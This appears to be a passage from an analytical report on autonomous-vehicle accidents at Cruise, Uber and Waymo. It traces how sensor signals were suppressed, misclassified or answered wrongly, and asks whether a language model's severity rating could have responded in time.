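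The wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and its speed sensor was working correctly. According to Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software took the difference in wheel speeds as a sign that a wheel-speed sensor had failed. The anomaly was still useful, because the degraded mode slowed the car whatever the cause. This probably prevented worse injuries, since the pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres.

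The car still took two seconds after the wheel spin to enter the degraded mode, and another three to stop. Stopping at the first wheel spin would have shortened the dragging, but a rule requiring this would also stop cars whose wheels slip on wet leaves.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A stationary robotaxi blocks traffic, though, and Koopman thinks Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over in response to public criticism of such blockages.

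### The Uber test car that didn't brake

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, and there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 71 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

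| Time before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Along the next lane or nowhere | Nothing |
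| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Detected an emergency and held back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The changes of class were so harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time. With only one position left, it could not calculate a speed, so it often treated the woman as standing still. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so a line through all the recorded positions would probably have pointed into the car's lane well before the emergency.

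The software also had no way to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, except by tracking those it had already classified as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing there, and their training covered the situation.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software used the second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

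Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s² per second, so braking took more than a second to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². The next table shows the estimated effect of each restriction, based on the recorded speeds and the assumption that the brakes follow every command exactly.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Delay, then gradual slowing (what happened) | 63 km/h |
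| Immediate braking with the same build-up limit | About 49 km/h |
| Immediate braking with the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later | About 35 km/h |

Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so at 35 km/h the car would have had about 30% of the energy it had at 63 km/h. Removing the delay would have helped, but about half of the possible reduction in speed depended on letting the braking force build up faster.

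The car, a Volvo, also came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. However, Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

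The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. It also notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and pay less attention the more rarely it fails, which suggests that having too few alerts can make them as careless as having too many.

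After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, removed the delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before. The lack of extra false alarms therefore doesn't show whether the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

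### The Waymo robotaxi that hit a utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions were met at the same time:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface for driving.
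2. The car's perception software had given the pole "a low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it sounds like a severity rating, perhaps an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs such a rating because it shouldn't brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block. Waymo also does not explain why the pole's score was low, or publish the value or how many seconds before the collision the software assigned it.

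The low score was therefore only one cause of the crash, which would not have happened if the map had included a hard edge. Waymo told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue", and it corrected both in all 672 affected cars. Correcting both is sensible because the next pole a car encounters may be missing from the map.

Waymo's cars also hit gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not specify which applied to each collision. Better sensors or training might help if the software failed to detect a chain, but not if it detected the chain and drove on.

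Collisions like these are useful as warnings because they repeat. Several collisions with chains are evidence of a defect, even if each one looks like bad luck, and a later one could injure someone, for example if the chain is at the height of a cyclist's neck. Waymo states that its internal safety process had identified gates and chains as a weakness before the regulator opened an investigation in May 2024. The improved software reached the whole fleet that December.

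### When nobody publishes a log

A video of a humanoid hitting someone is much weaker evidence than these records. Suppose a clip shows a robot's arm striking a bystander at a trade fair, and the manufacturer publishes neither a cause nor a log. At least four explanations would fit:

- A joint sensor froze, and the controller kept pushing the arm towards a position it had already reached. The joint readings would show this.
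- The robot stumbled and swung its arm to keep its balance. Its motion sensors would have registered the stumble first.
- Somebody was steering the robot remotely and made a mistake. The log of commands would show who or what ordered the movement.
- The robot was performing a fixed routine correctly, and the bystander stood too close. The organisers should then have kept people further away.

The clip doesn't rule out any of these explanations, so calling the event an attack, or even a malfunction, would be a guess. Each explanation would require a different remedy. The clip also doesn't show whether a warning sign appeared early enough to act on.

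Cruise's staff made a similar mistake. On the night of the crash, the longest clip they had from the car lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging. Luu notes that the communications team unknowingly drafted a false statement for journalists, saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. A 45-second video showing the dragging became available nearly five hours after the crash, but nobody at Cruise received a notification for another four hours.

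### Where the warnings were lost

A warning can fail because there is no signal, or because the software suppresses the signal, misclassifies it, or responds to it wrongly. Most of these accidents involved more than one of these failures.

| Type of failure | Cruise | Uber | Waymo's pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Partly: the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view near the impact | No: radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds ahead | Apparently not: the software had given the pole a score |
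| Signal suppressed | None known | Braking delayed for a second, and Volvo's braking switched off | None known |
| Signal misclassified | Frontal impact classified as a side collision | Woman classified as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | Pole given a low damage score |
| Wrong response | Pulled over instead of staying put | Slowed gradually instead of braking hard | Drove into the pole while pulling over |

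In all three cases, the sensors registered the person or object, but the software misclassified what they had measured. Rules that don't depend on the classification would therefore have helped more than extra sensors. The Cruise car could have stayed still after any collision until a person had checked the scene. Uber's software could have tracked anything moving towards the car's lane, whatever its class, as it was changed to do after the crash. Waymo's software could have avoided every permanent object in the car's path, whatever score the object received.

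Such rules cause more false alarms. A car that avoids every object will stop for plastic bags, and Uber introduced its delay to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. Staying still is also wrong for some machines, since an arm that holds its position can keep a person trapped.

Frequent changes in how the software classifies an object could also serve as a warning. Uber's software reclassified the woman at least half a dozen times in less than five seconds, which suggests that none of its classifications was reliable. A monitor could have slowed the car as a precaution after the third change. The NTSB doesn't report how often classifications changed in ordinary driving, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a rule would have caused.

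Three accidents are too few to show how common each type of failure is. This section includes them because they became public and have good records, so they may not be typical. The records also leave out every case in which a wheel spun with nobody under the car, so they don't show how reliable wheel slip is as a sign of danger.

Larger collections of incidents can have the same problem. Before closing its investigation of the now-defunct company Cruise, the US road safety regulator NHTSA analysed reports that the company had identified. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of them were collisions, three with injuries. Collisions therefore make up 0.4% of these reports, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of times Cruise's cars met a pedestrian, including encounters that nobody reported.

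Cruise estimated that, before the software update, its defect could have caused a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash occurred. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance was 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and 5% if it was one per 100 million. One crash makes the higher rate more plausible but does not rule out the lower one.

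### Could a language model have helped in time?

None of the investigators tested whether a language model's severity rating could have prevented these accidents. The analysis below is based on their timelines and assumes that the model takes either 2 seconds to answer, as in the time budget for the example arm, or 3.1 seconds, the average for the model that the AESOP drone used. Newer models may be faster.

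| Case | When the model receives the record | Latest useful moment for an answer | Time available | Would the answer come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, before impact | The other car hits the woman, 2.9 s before impact | Last chance to avoid her by braking, 0.78 s before impact | 2.1 s | Barely at 2 s, not at 3.1 s |
| Cruise, after impact | The robotaxi hits the woman | The car moves again, 1.83 s after impact | 1.8 s | No |
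| Cruise, during the dragging | The wheel spins, 3.8 s after impact | The degraded mode begins, 5.8 s after impact | 2.0 s | No gain over the degraded mode |
| Uber | The class starts to alternate, 3.8 s before impact | Last chance to stop with full braking, about 2 s before impact | 1.8 s | No |
| Waymo's pole | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible to tell |

If the Uber software had consulted the model earlier, when the radar first detected the woman, either answer would have arrived in time. But the record would have described her as a vehicle outside the car's path, which gave no reason for alarm. The camera image would not have helped either, because the woman became visible in the recording only about two seconds before impact.

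In the Cruise case, the deadline was 1.83 seconds because the car moved again. A car that has stopped after a collision can wait 20 seconds for an answer, or several minutes for a person, though it blocks a lane while it waits. If the Cruise car had waited, even a slow model could have helped decide whether it was safe to move.

The rating would then depend on the record. If it contained only "side collision, no pedestrian detected", a model might well rate the event as minor. The language model in the driving study by Elhafsi and colleagues was similarly unable to detect that a description was wrong. If the record showed that the software had lost track of a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact and that her position was unknown, the rubric for the example arm would require the model to treat her as within reach and give the highest rating.

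A fixed rule could do the same in milliseconds. Under such a rule, if the software lost track of a person shortly before a collision, the car would stay still until somebody located that person. But an engineer has to think of this rule in advance. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" in internal discussions after the crash. A language model might help at the design stage by suggesting such scenarios, if engineers took the suggestions seriously.

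Likewise, before Waymo's software went into use, a model could have reviewed a list of objects and their damage scores and flagged a utility pole's score as too low. This would have worked only if the software had recognised the object as a pole, and Waymo does not disclose whether it did.

A severity rating could have made the clearest difference after the car had stopped, when the company had minutes rather than seconds to act. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team classified it as a minor collision, because the remote staff had described it that way, and the team didn't upgrade it to a major incident until two hours after the crash. Yet the remote staff had received a three-second clip within seconds, and some of them had seen the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors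 did.

A model with that clip and a clear rubric could have rated the crash as severe within a minute, although the ASIMOV tests suggest that models recognise danger less reliably in video than in text. A severity floor would be more dependable. Under this rule, every collision that may involve a pedestrian would trigger an emergency call and count as major until someone confirmed that nobody was hurt.
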